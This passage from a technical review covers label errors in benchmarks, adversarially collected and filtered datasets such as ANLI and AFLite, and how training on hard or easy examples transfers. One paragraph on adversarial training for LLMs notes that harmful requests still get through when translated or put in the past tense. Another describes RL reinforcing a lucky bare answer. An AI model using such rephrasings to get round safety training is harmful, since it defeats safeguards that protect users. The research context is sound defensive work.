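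Confident learning does about as well as the gradient method, with an average AUC of 0.969 against 0.958 over 11 noisy settings, but it requires training four more models. It flags more of the wrong labels but also more of the correct ones, so 85% of the labels it flags are wrong, compared with 94% for the gradient method. Precision was much lower in Northcutt and colleagues' audit, where crowdworkers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels as errors.

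*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) flags questions in language-model benchmarks using a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates each question's properties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer key, compared with 3% of the others. Language models can also check labels directly. In Brunello and colleagues' study, reviewers could bring FOLIO's formulas to 90% accuracy by checking fewer than 20% of them when a model chose the order, but needed to check more than 76% without the model's help.

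But a checker that works on one dataset may fail on another. Guo counted a label as wrong when both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected it. On ImageNet images that classifiers had failed on, this method found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of its verdicts were right. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, it found only one of the roughly 14 errors that a human annotator had marked.

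The errors that automatic cleaning misses are usually plausible ones. In a version of CIFAR-100 with human labels, Li and colleagues' method caught 54% of the wrong labels that came from an unrelated group of classes but only 28% of those that came from a related class. A cleaned dataset may therefore still contain the systematic confusions that most shift a model's decisions.

### Disagreement that is not error

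Some test items have no single correct label. Philippov and colleagues asked three professional lexicographers to review 363 suspicious test items. All three chose the same dictionary sense for only 35.5% of them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54. For "evidence" in a sentence about a court ruling, two chose the everyday sense and one chose the legal sense, each with a reasonable argument. When the researchers merged closely related senses, the same three choices matched on 63.1% of items, and kappa rose to 0.74. These items were unusually difficult, so agreement on the whole test set is probably higher.

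VQA v2 is a set of questions about images, each with ten human answers. Guo found that for 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the annotators had given the official answer. In FOLIO, Brunello and colleagues classified 17.8% of the items as ambiguous because more than one logical translation was defensible. Excluding these items raised Gemma's accuracy on the corrected data from 74.2% to 82.7%.

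Disagreement between annotators lowers scores much as random test errors do. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a fifth of the items and each label comes from one annotator, the best possible score is 80 + 20 × 0.6 = 92%. This makes the dataset look harder without creating a shortfall. Unlike random errors, disagreement can't be fixed by relabelling, because new annotators will split in the same way. Collecting several labels per item helps distinguish the two, because a majority vote removes occasional slips, but real disagreement still shows in the split of labels. With only a few reviewers, as in the corrections to SICK, the two are hard to tell apart.

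## Datasets made hard by testing them against a model

Some builders deliberately make a dataset harder by keeping the examples that a particular model gets wrong. They hope that a model trained on such data will have to learn the task instead of shortcuts. But these examples are chosen because they were hard for one model at one time, so the dataset contains few of the cases that this model handles well, which include most ordinary cases.

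### How builders use a model to select examples

In adversarial data collection, people write examples to try to fool a live model. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used this method for reading comprehension. A worker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the correct answer. The model then answers the same question by marking a span of words in the passage. If the two answers share enough words (an F1 above 40%), the model's answer counts as correct and the worker tries again. Otherwise, other people check the question.

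In adversarial filtering, a program removes the easy examples from an existing dataset. The best-known version, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied it in detail. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on a small part of the dataset, such as 10%, and set that part aside.
2. Use this model to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
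3. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one portion and let it predict the labels of the rest.
4. For each example, calculate the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the examples with the highest shares, if they reach a chosen threshold, and go back to step 3. Stop when too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

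Filtering reduced the SNLI training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. RoBERTa's native accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, compared with 88.3% for a random sample of 92,000 pairs. The accuracy of a hypothesis-only RoBERTa fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter removed many annotation artefacts. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples.

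### Why one model's failures cover ordinary cases badly

The coverage bound predicts which direction of transfer should suffer. Suppose a filter keeps exactly the examples that a model gets wrong. Write E for the model's overall error rate and e for its error rate on one kind of case. If that kind has a share p of the ordinary data, its share of the filtered data is p × e/E. The density ratios are therefore

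from ordinary to filtered data: e/E, which is at most 1/E

from filtered to ordinary data: E/e, which is infinite if e = 0.

If the filtering model gets 10% of the ordinary data wrong and only those cases are kept, no kind of case can be more than ten times as common in the filtered data as in the ordinary data. A later model with a 1% error rate on the ordinary data can therefore have an error rate of at most 10% on the filtered data. But a low error rate on the filtered data doesn't guarantee a low one on the ordinary data. If the filtering model never misses a question about dates, the filtered data contains no such questions, and a later model could score perfectly on it while getting every question about dates wrong. A pretrained model may still answer those questions correctly.

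Selecting the examples a model fails on also raises the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, and the model disagrees with all of these and with 10% of the correct labels. It then fails on 2% + 9.8% = 11.8% of the examples, and about 17% of those failures are labelling errors. Builders therefore need to check the labels after selecting the examples.

### A randomised comparison

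*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest thing to a controlled test of transfer between hard and easy data. The researchers randomly assigned workers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA, a similar language model, and the third wrote questions without a model. All groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions for each, and received the same base pay. Workers in the first two groups earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions.

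For each passage, Kaushik and colleagues counted the questions that had fooled BERT. They drew the same number at random from all the questions the BERT group had written about that passage, and as many again from the ordinary questions. This gave three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, on the same passages.

| Model | Training questions | Tested on questions that fooled BERT | Tested on ordinary questions | Three other adversarial sets | Eleven other sets |
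|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fooled BERT | 34.4 | 47.5 | 16.9 | 24.5 |
| BERT | Sample from BERT group | 37.7 | 62.4 | 19.5 | 31.6 |
| BERT | Ordinary | 33.6 | 68.6 | 17.7 | 34.9 |
| ELECTRA | Fooled BERT | 40.2 | 56.1 | 20.6 | 30.4 |
| ELECTRA | Sample from BERT group | 42.1 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 35.7 |
| ELECTRA | Ordinary | 39.2 | 69.3 | 20.6 | 37.6 |
| RoBERTa | Fooled BERT | 49.2 | 67.9 | 32.8 | 38.3 |
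| RoBERTa | Sample from BERT group | 48.0 | 72.5 | 33.5 | 43.0 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 42.9 | 74.4 | 24.3 | 45.7 |

*Percentage of answers that exactly match the annotator's, averaged over ten runs, from Kaushik and colleagues. The last two columns are averages worked out from their scores. The three adversarial sets are those of Bartolo and colleagues. The eleven others leave out DROP, which its makers also built against a model.*

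The questions that fooled BERT are much harder than the ordinary ones by native score. BERT's shortfall is 21.1 points when it trains on these hard questions and is tested on the ordinary ones, and 0.8 points in the other direction. The 21.1-point figure is uncertain because BERT's score on the ordinary questions had a standard deviation of 10.0 points between runs. ELECTRA's shortfalls are 13.2 and 1.0 points, while RoBERTa's are nearly equal at 6.5 and 6.3.

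The drop would hide this failure, because BERT's score rises by 13.1 points when it moves from the hard questions to the ordinary ones.

Most of the shortfall came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. When trained on the random sample from the same group, BERT fell short by 6.2 points on ordinary questions, ELECTRA by 3.5 and RoBERTa by 1.9. Training on this sample also gave better results on the other adversarial sets than training on only the questions that fooled the model. The questions that failed to fool it were evidently useful for training.

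The types of questions in the datasets fit the coverage explanation. Each development set had 1,130 questions. Among those that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 in the ordinary set. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so workers paid to fool it had little reason to ask about them.

Kaushik and colleagues also mixed each training set with 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. RoBERTa trained on the hard questions alone scored 41.4% on the Natural Questions development set. Training on the hard mixture raised this to 72.6%, close to the 73.0% from training on the ordinary mixture. But on the study's own ordinary questions, the model trained on the hard mixture scored 58.3%, compared with 75.0% for the one trained on the ordinary mixture. The added data made up for training on hard questions when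 the model was tested on Natural Questions, but not when it was tested on the study's ordinary questions.

### Stronger and weaker models in the loop

Bartolo and colleagues got more favourable results. They used three models, BERT, RoBERTa and the older BiDAF, all trained on SQuAD, a large reading-comprehension dataset whose writers did not test their questions against a model. For each model, they collected 10,000 training questions written to fool it. For comparison, they took 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages.

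| Source | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

*F1 of RoBERTa on each test set, averaged over ten runs, from Bartolo and colleagues.*

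RoBERTa lost only 2.8 points on SQuAD when it was trained on questions written against BiDAF. It lost 7.7 points when the questions were written against BERT and 10.7 when they were written against RoBERTa. A weak model fails on many kinds of question, so the questions it fails on are more like ordinary data. Bartolo and colleagues point out that SQuAD is the limiting case, in which the model always fails and every question enters the dataset.

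In each of these pairs, the shortfall is larger from SQuAD to the adversarial set, at 10.5, 15.8 and 18.9 points. The apparent contradiction with Kaushik and colleagues comes mainly from this direction. In exact matches, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD fell 17.6 points short on questions written against BERT, compared with 6.3 points from ordinary to adversarial questions in the randomised study. The shortfalls from adversarial to ordinary questions were closer, at 9.1 and 6.5 points.

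Part of that difference comes from how the test questions were selected. Bartolo and colleagues selected questions that SQuAD-trained models fail, so any model trained on SQuAD starts at a disadvantage. In the randomised study, the model in the loop had been trained on Natural Questions, and the selection did not target models trained on the new ordinary questions. The same pool of workers also wrote both the ordinary and the hard questions.

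Transfer also depends on how well a model can learn from hard data. BiDAF scored 20.9 on SQuAD after training on questions it had answered wrongly, compared with 54.3 after training on SQuAD itself. When Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions plus those written against RoBERTa, it lost nothing on SQuAD (86.5 against 86.3) and gained 19.2 points on the adversarial test set.

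### Adversarial NLI in both directions

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to natural language inference over three rounds. Workers received a passage and a label and wrote a hypothesis with that label, trying to make the model answer wrongly. For each passage and label, they had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. The first round used BERT, and the next two used copies of RoBERTa, each time retrained on the data collected so far. The dataset, ANLI, has 162,865 training examples.

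| Source | SNLI | MultiNLI | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 92.6 | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| ANLI | 83.5 | 86.3 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 |
| All three and FEVER | 92.6 | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

*Accuracy of RoBERTa in per cent, from Nie and colleagues. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI. MultiNLI scores are for the same genres as the training set.*

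Training on ANLI transfers well to the easier datasets. A model trained on ANLI scores only 9.1 points below the joint SNLI and MultiNLI model on SNLI and 4.5 points below it on MultiNLI, even though the joint model had nearly six times as many training examples. In the other direction, from SNLI and MultiNLI to ANLI, the shortfall is 18 to 24 points. As with SQuAD, selection contributes to this gap, because the models used to select ANLI's examples had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. Selection also explains how accuracy in ANLI's rounds 2 and 3 can be below the 33% expected from guessing.

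Most of ANLI's training data did not fool a model. The models that writers were trying to fool agreed with the writer's label on 81% of the examples, and Nie and colleagues kept these for training. Only the development and test sets consist entirely of confirmed model failures. As training data, ANLI therefore resembles the random sample in the study by Kaushik and colleagues more than the set of questions that fooled the model.

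The native scores in rounds 2 and 3 are also weak baselines, so those shortfalls are measured against a model that already performs poorly. An ANLI-trained RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses scored 42.6% and 41.5% there, almost as high as the full model's scores.

### Twenty rounds of collection

Data from a single round reflects the weaknesses of one adversary. If the builders retrain the adversary after each round, workers have to find new weaknesses, and the combined failures may cover much more of the task. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They used only ten passages so that models could improve quickly, and collected 550 hypotheses per round in each of three conditions: no model, a fixed model, and a model retrained after every round.

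Experts wrote the test set, about 1,000 hypotheses on the same passages, without testing them against a model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy. After 20 rounds, training on data written against the updated model was best, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. ALBERT, a model that had not been used to collect the data, reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data written against the fixed model and 85.8% with data written against the updated one.

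The examples written against the updated model used more varied words and more complex sentences. A hypothesis-only model scored 69.7% on them, compared with 75.4% on the ordinary data. But each of these examples cost about twice as much, and the benefit did not extend beyond the ten passages. On HANS and MultiNLI, all three conditions gave about the same accuracy as the starting model. That model had already been trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, so even the adversarial condition built on a large amount of ordinary data.

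### Filtering and imitating difficult examples

Le Bras and colleagues tested whether filtering makes a better training set. With a looser threshold, AFLite kept 182,000 SNLI pairs. They trained RoBERTa separately on these pairs, on a random sample of the same size and on all of SNLI, then compared the resulting models on the HANS pairs that are not entailments.

| Training data | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
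|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random 182,000 pairs | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered 182,000 pairs | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Le Bras and colleagues.*

The filter evidently weakened a shortcut, although a model that answered "entailment" less often would also gain on these pairs. Differences on most other outside tests were small. Discarding data did more harm in image classification. On ImageNet-A, a classifier trained on the filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4%, against 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the whole dataset. These outside tests do not measure how well a model trained on the filtered data handles the easy examples that AFLite removed.

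Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, used difficult examples as patterns for new ones. They started with the quarter of MultiNLI on which RoBERTa's confidence in the correct label varied most during training. These are borderline cases for the model, not ones it always gets wrong. For each, they found four similar examples with the same label and asked GPT-3 to write more like them. They kept the half on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most, and two crowdworkers labelled each new example, revising it if necessary.

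WANLI has 102,885 training pairs, about a quarter as many as MultiNLI, but RoBERTa did better on all eight outside test sets when trained on WANLI. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS, from 32.4% to 41.1% on ANLI, and from 68.3% to 70.1% on FEVER. Training on WANLI also gave better results than training on ANLI on three outside sets, including HANS, where the ANLI-trained model scored 80.6%. Combining WANLI with MultiNLI lowered the HANS score to 82.0%, so adding ordinary data does not always help. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to test each step separately, so the gain could come from the choice of borderline cases, the variety in GPT-3's output or the human review.

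### Why the results differ

The amount of ordinary material in training explains more of these results than the presence of an adversary. The worst losses on ordinary questions came from training only on successful attacks. ANLI also kept the unsuccessful attacks, and the mixture with SQuAD kept everything. The strength of the adversary matters too, because a stronger one fails on fewer ordinary cases, which leaves fewer of them in the training data. Additional rounds of collection can restore variety, but Wallace and colleagues showed this only for a fixed set of passages.

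Label checking is another likely reason, though none of these comparisons isolates it from the other reasons. In ANLI, other people confirmed only about half of the apparent model errors. Nie and colleagues found that confirmed errors were much more useful for training than unconfirmed ones. Wallace and colleagues had at least three other workers label every example and discarded examples without strong agreement. Kaushik and colleagues had workers check only about 20% of the questions and removed all work by people who made too many errors, so more bad questions may have remained among the successful attacks.

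### Whether the test sets are fair

Suppose two models each get 90% of ordinary examples right, and their errors are independent. On a test set made from the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that such tests favor models whose errors differ from the first model's, rather than models that make fewer errors. They add that selecting one model's failures can remove whole skills from a test because that model already handles them well.

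On round 2 of ANLI, the RoBERTa models used as adversaries averaged 19.3%, while the weaker BERT model scored 32.6% after training on nearly the same data. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa beat BERT by more than four points.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four test sets with AFLite, using 18 models as adversaries. Stronger adversaries generally made the tests harder for every model, but especially for models built from the same pretrained network as the adversary. With the strongest adversary, every model scored below 45% on MultiNLI, and most scores were so close that small differences changed the models' ranking. The filter also kept too many examples on which annotators disagreed.

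Defenders of the method reply that the difficulty is not specific to one model. Training on questions written against the older BiDAF model raised RoBERTa's F1 on questions written against RoBERTa from 22.1 to 39.9, close to the 41.0 it reached when trained on questions written against RoBERTa itself. But some of the difficulty is specific to a single trained copy. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a new random start, it correctly answered 18.9% of the test questions, all of which the original copy had got wrong. They therefore suggest using several adversary models at once. Nie and colleagues did this with copies of RoBERTa in their later rounds, and they propose using more varied groups of models and adding new rounds whenever a test becomes too easy. To measure a directional gap, it is safer to use a type of model that had no part in building either dataset,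 or to define difficulty by the results of many models.

### Adversarial training of recent language models

The models trained in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier. In the randomised study, RoBERTa lost less performance on ordinary questions than BERT did, so today's much stronger models may lose less still. But testing questions against a stronger model also leaves a narrower set that the model fails, and training on a narrower set tends to increase the loss.

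Training language models to resist attacks can run into the same coverage problem. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that training on small, fixed sets of harmful prompts generalises poorly because the sets cover too little of the variety of language. Models trained this way can still fail when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. The paper proposes replacing the fixed sets with a model that generates varied prompts.

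Adversarial training need not damage other abilities. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training language-model agents to protect the interests of the person they act for. After this training, the small model Qwen3-4B's score rose from 88.9% to 92.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 61.6% to 63.9% on a test of choosing story endings. The model also did slightly better on two harder mathematics sets. These results come from a single training run. Because the benchmarks test different tasks from the training, they are evidence about general ability, not about transfer from hard to easy examples of one task.

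## Training language models on hard or easy examples

Most of the datasets compared so far differ in several ways at once. Researchers test whether difficulty alone makes transfer asymmetric by splitting a single benchmark by difficulty, training a model on one part and testing it on another. All the questions come from the same source and follow the same labeling rules, so differences in those rules can't explain a performance gap, though the parts may still cover different topics.

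### Rating questions by how models answer them

The most detailed study of this kind is by Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They rated questions using item response theory, the method from educational testing that Land used to find faulty benchmark questions. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. Here the students were language models. Kordi and colleagues used the simplest version, the Rasch model:

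probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher.

The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results that covered 4,354 to 5,870 models on each of six benchmarks: ARC (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), BBH (assorted reasoning tasks) and MuSR (puzzles based on long stories). Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions by β and divided them into ten equal bins.

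When every model answers every question, this order is the same as the ranking by the share of models that get each question right. It is therefore very stable, and a random quarter of the models gave almost the same order. More complex formulas, which allow for guessing and other effects, worked less well. One of them placed questions that no model got right in the middle of the scale.

A single difficulty scale is still a simplification. The Rasch formula implies that extra difficulty lowers every model's log-odds of success by the same amount, but *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that more capable models lose more as questions require deeper reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that a model with the right trick for one problem tends to solve the whole family of related problems, whatever its general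 ability. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), only one model in ten solved each of the two hardest spatial puzzles shown, and neither was among the overall leaders.

Questions that are hard for models are often easy for people. ARC's hardest bin includes a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, while MMLU-Pro's easiest bin includes a college question about classifying an enzyme. The number of reasoning steps correlated moderately with β on GSM8K (0.49) but hardly at all on MATH (−0.08).

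### Training on one bin at a time

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on each bin, tested it on the other nine bins, and compared its scores with the model's scores before fine-tuning.

Transfer was strongest between neighbouring bins and weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse than before, whether the training examples were easier or harder than the test examples. On MMLU-Pro, the largest Qwen model did well on easy bins after training on the easiest one, but its results got worse quickly in the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered its accuracy on easy questions. Fine-tuning made almost no difference on ARC. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, but the Llama models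 mostly did not.

The BBH result shows that training only on hard examples can hurt performance on easy ones from the same benchmark. The cause may still be coverage, because BBH combines very different tasks, and its easiest and hardest bins may not contain the same tasks.

These losses are not shortfalls, because measuring a shortfall requires a fair native score. Kordi and colleagues had none, since each bin served as both a training set and a test set, and they left the diagonal of the matrix empty. Comparing a model's scores before and after training also treats easy and hard questions differently. A model that already gets nearly all the easy questions right can lose far more on them than it can gain. On the hardest multiple-choice questions, a model may start below chance, so it could improve just by answering more randomly.

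The individual results are also noisy. A MuSR bin has about 76 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 6 percentage points, and all the training runs used the same random seed.

### An earlier result in favour of easy data

A year earlier, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion. They wanted to know whether people could train models for hard tasks using only easy examples, which are cheaper to label correctly. Their main model was Llama 2 70B, which is now several generations old. They either put eight or ten examples in its prompt or trained on 160 examples, and tested it on hard questions from four benchmarks. Their measure was

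supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where each term is the accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, no data or hard data. If the untrained model scores 50%, hard data raises this to 60% and easy data to 58%, then easy data recovers 80% of the gain.

In most of Hase and colleagues' experiments, training on easy data recovered between 70% and 100% of the improvement that training on hard data gave on hard test questions. They suggest that a few examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, and that the difficulty of those examples hardly matters. If so, transfer should be good in both directions, but only because the training teaches the model little that is new.

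### Reinforcement learning on hard and easy problems

The studies that favour hard data mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks the final results, and training makes the successful answers more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to reproduce answers it is given.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of five difficulty levels of mathematics problems. Level 1 problems require applying a basic rule, and level 5 problems require reasoning from axioms. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the levels using written definitions.

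| Trained on | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 92.5 | 87.5 | 77.5 | 65.0 | 22.5 |
| Level 1 | 97.5 | 82.5 | 75.0 | 72.5 | 32.5 |
| Level 2 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 35.0 |
| Level 3 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 72.5 | 45.0 |
| Level 4 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 47.5 |
| Level 5 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 47.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent on each level of the test set, from Chen and colleagues.*

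Training on level 1 raised the model's score on level 5 from 22.5% to 32.5%. Chen and colleagues stress that this is 65 points below the 97.5% it scored on level 1, but most of that gap reflects the difficulty of level 5, where the model also scored low before training. Training on level 5 improved the scores on every level except level 2, where the score did not change.

A model trained on level 1 falls 15 points short on level 5, while one trained on level 5 falls 2.5 points short on level 1, so the harder level is the better source of training data. The two directions look much more alike on the measure used by Hase and colleagues. Training on level 1 recovered 40% of the possible gain on level 5, and training on level 5 recovered 50% of the possible gain on level 1. The 50% figure is very uncertain, though. Scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that each level has 40 problems,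 so the shortfall on level 1 would be a single problem.

The gap almost disappeared with the 7-billion-parameter model. On level 5, the model scored 50.0% after training on level 1 and 52.5% after training on level 5. Both versions scored 97.5% on level 1. For both model sizes, Chen and colleagues picked the stage of training that gave the best score on this same test set.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, defined a problem's difficulty by how often the model solved it in five or ten attempts before training. They then trained the model on a tenth of the problems, chosen in one of four ways.

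| Model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |

*Gain in percentage points on the GSM8K test set, from Pikus and colleagues.*

The test set has the ordinary mix of difficulty, so training on the hardest problems prepared the models well for questions that were mostly easier. Pikus and colleagues did not report scores for the easy questions alone. They also tested Qwen3-4B on a 15-question mathematics competition, where training on the hardest problems raised its score from 33.3% to 40.0%, a gain of one question.

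The advantage of hard problems comes largely from the training method. Both studies used GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of n answers is mixed is

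1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that eight answers include both right and wrong ones is 99% when p is 50%, 57% when p is 10% or 90%, and 8% when p is 1% or 99%. Easy problems stop being useful because the model soon solves them every time. When Qwen3-4B was trained on GSM8K, 4% of the steps on the easiest problems gave any signal, compared with 34% on the hardest. Llama 3.1 8B started out weaker on GSM8K and still got some easy problems wrong, so 21% of its steps on them gave a signal. Its gains were much closer together than Qwen3-4B's, at 36.5 points from the easiest problems and 40.3 from the hardest.

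*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that problems that are far too hard can be worse for training than ones that are far too easy, although by the same formula both should be equally useless. In its experiments with two Qwen mathematics models, medium problems helped most and hard ones least, and training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset. When the researchers trained a model on one problem at a time, some hard problems reduced its accuracy on other problems below its starting level.

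The rare successes on these problems were often lucky. For one geometry problem, the model wrote only the number 40, and the checker rewarded it. GRPO gives rare successes a large weight, so a single success among eight answers has an advantage of 2.6, compared with 1 when half succeed. Training can therefore reinforce a shortcut because it once produced the right number.

The two results are compatible if "hard" means different things in each. Pikus and colleagues' hardest problems were school exercises that the models could sometimes solve. Similarly, in *Chart-RL* (2026), which trains models to read charts, the models initially succeeded on hard tasks about 20% of the time. Training on these tasks improved both test scores, while training on easy tasks slightly lowered them.

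A handful of attempts is also a poor way to identify problems that are too hard. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined a set of supposedly unlearnable problems and found that the set ranged from 74 to 228 problems, depending on how the measurements were combined. Models improved on the problems originally reported as unlearnable, but at about a third of the rate for learnable ones.

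### Usable information and failure on simple examples

An older study of NLI found cases in which transfer worked from simple to hard but not from hard to simple. Chen and Gao (2022), in *CURRICULUM*, collected datasets for 36 linguistic phenomena, such as negation, counting and puns, and converted them all to NLI. They split each one by usable information, which measures how much the input helps a particular kind of model to predict the label. For a single example, it is

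log₂ P(correct label, given the input) − log₂ P(correct label, given no input)

where P comes from one model fine-tuned on the full examples and another fine-tuned on the labels with empty inputs. Suppose the second model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the input raises this to 0.9, it provides 0.85 bits of usable information. If the input lowers it to 0.1, the result is −2.3 bits, which means that the input misleads the model. The average over all the examples is the usable information of the dataset.

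Chen and Gao put examples with high values in a simple part and examples with low values in a hard part. They then fine-tuned a RoBERTa model already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and FEVER. Of the 36 phenomena, the model transferred well in both directions on 22.2% and failed in both on 58.3%. On five, or about 14%, it transferred well from simple to hard but poorly from hard to simple. Chen and Gao suggest that the hard part contains too little usable information for the model to learn the phenomenon.

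This explanation is plausible where the model also does badly on the hard part after training on it. It doesn't fit the relational knowledge example, one of the phenomena on which transfer failed in both directions. There, the model scored 98% when trained and tested on the hard part and 83% when trained and tested on the simple part, so the "hard" part was easier by native score. The shortfall was 30 points from hard to simple and 60 points from simple to hard.

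A reversed shortcut, like the one in the two-feature calculation, could produce such scores. If a word usually signals entailment, the exceptions have low usable information and end up in the hard part, where the same word then signals the opposite. Mislabeled examples would also collect there. Chen and Gao tested neither possibility and reported only the best of several runs.

### Why the studies disagree

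Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated transfer because they used human ratings of difficulty. If many questions that people find hard are easy for models, the easy and hard sets overlap, and training on either will look equally good. This can't be the whole explanation, since Hase and colleagues also got good transfer with a measure based on models' errors.

The training method probably matters more. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised and reinforcement learning on artificial logic and arithmetic problems with a controlled number of reasoning steps or other elements, training models on easier problems and testing them on harder ones. After reinforcement learning on problems with one to five steps, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on ten-step problems rose from 5% to about 60%. Supervised training helped less, and on two of the three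 kinds of problem it sometimes made models worse. Presenting the training problems from easy to hard, from hard to easy or in random order made no consistent difference.

Supervised training can lower a model's accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of the examples. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on MATH's ordinary question-answer pairs, its accuracy on the benchmark fell from 62.2% to 17.2%, whereas reinforcement learning on the same training set raised it to 64.6%. Kordi and colleagues had the same problem with MATH, so they replaced the official solutions with ones the models had written. Some of the losses they measured on other benchmarks may come from the form of the training answers.

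The result also depends on how large the difference in difficulty is. Hase and colleagues compared two or three broad levels in most of their experiments, while Kordi and colleagues could compare the easiest tenth of a benchmark with the hardest. Transfer weakened when Hase and colleagues widened the difference. For college science questions, eighth-grade examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the gain from college examples, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

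Easy data can be better for training because hard questions are more difficult to label correctly. In a simulation by Hase and colleagues, training on easy data gave better results on hard college questions than training on hard data when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. But wrong labels don't explain the results of Kordi and colleagues, who found only five in GSM8K's hardest bin, less than 4% of its questions, and no sign of systematic errors in the other benchmarks.

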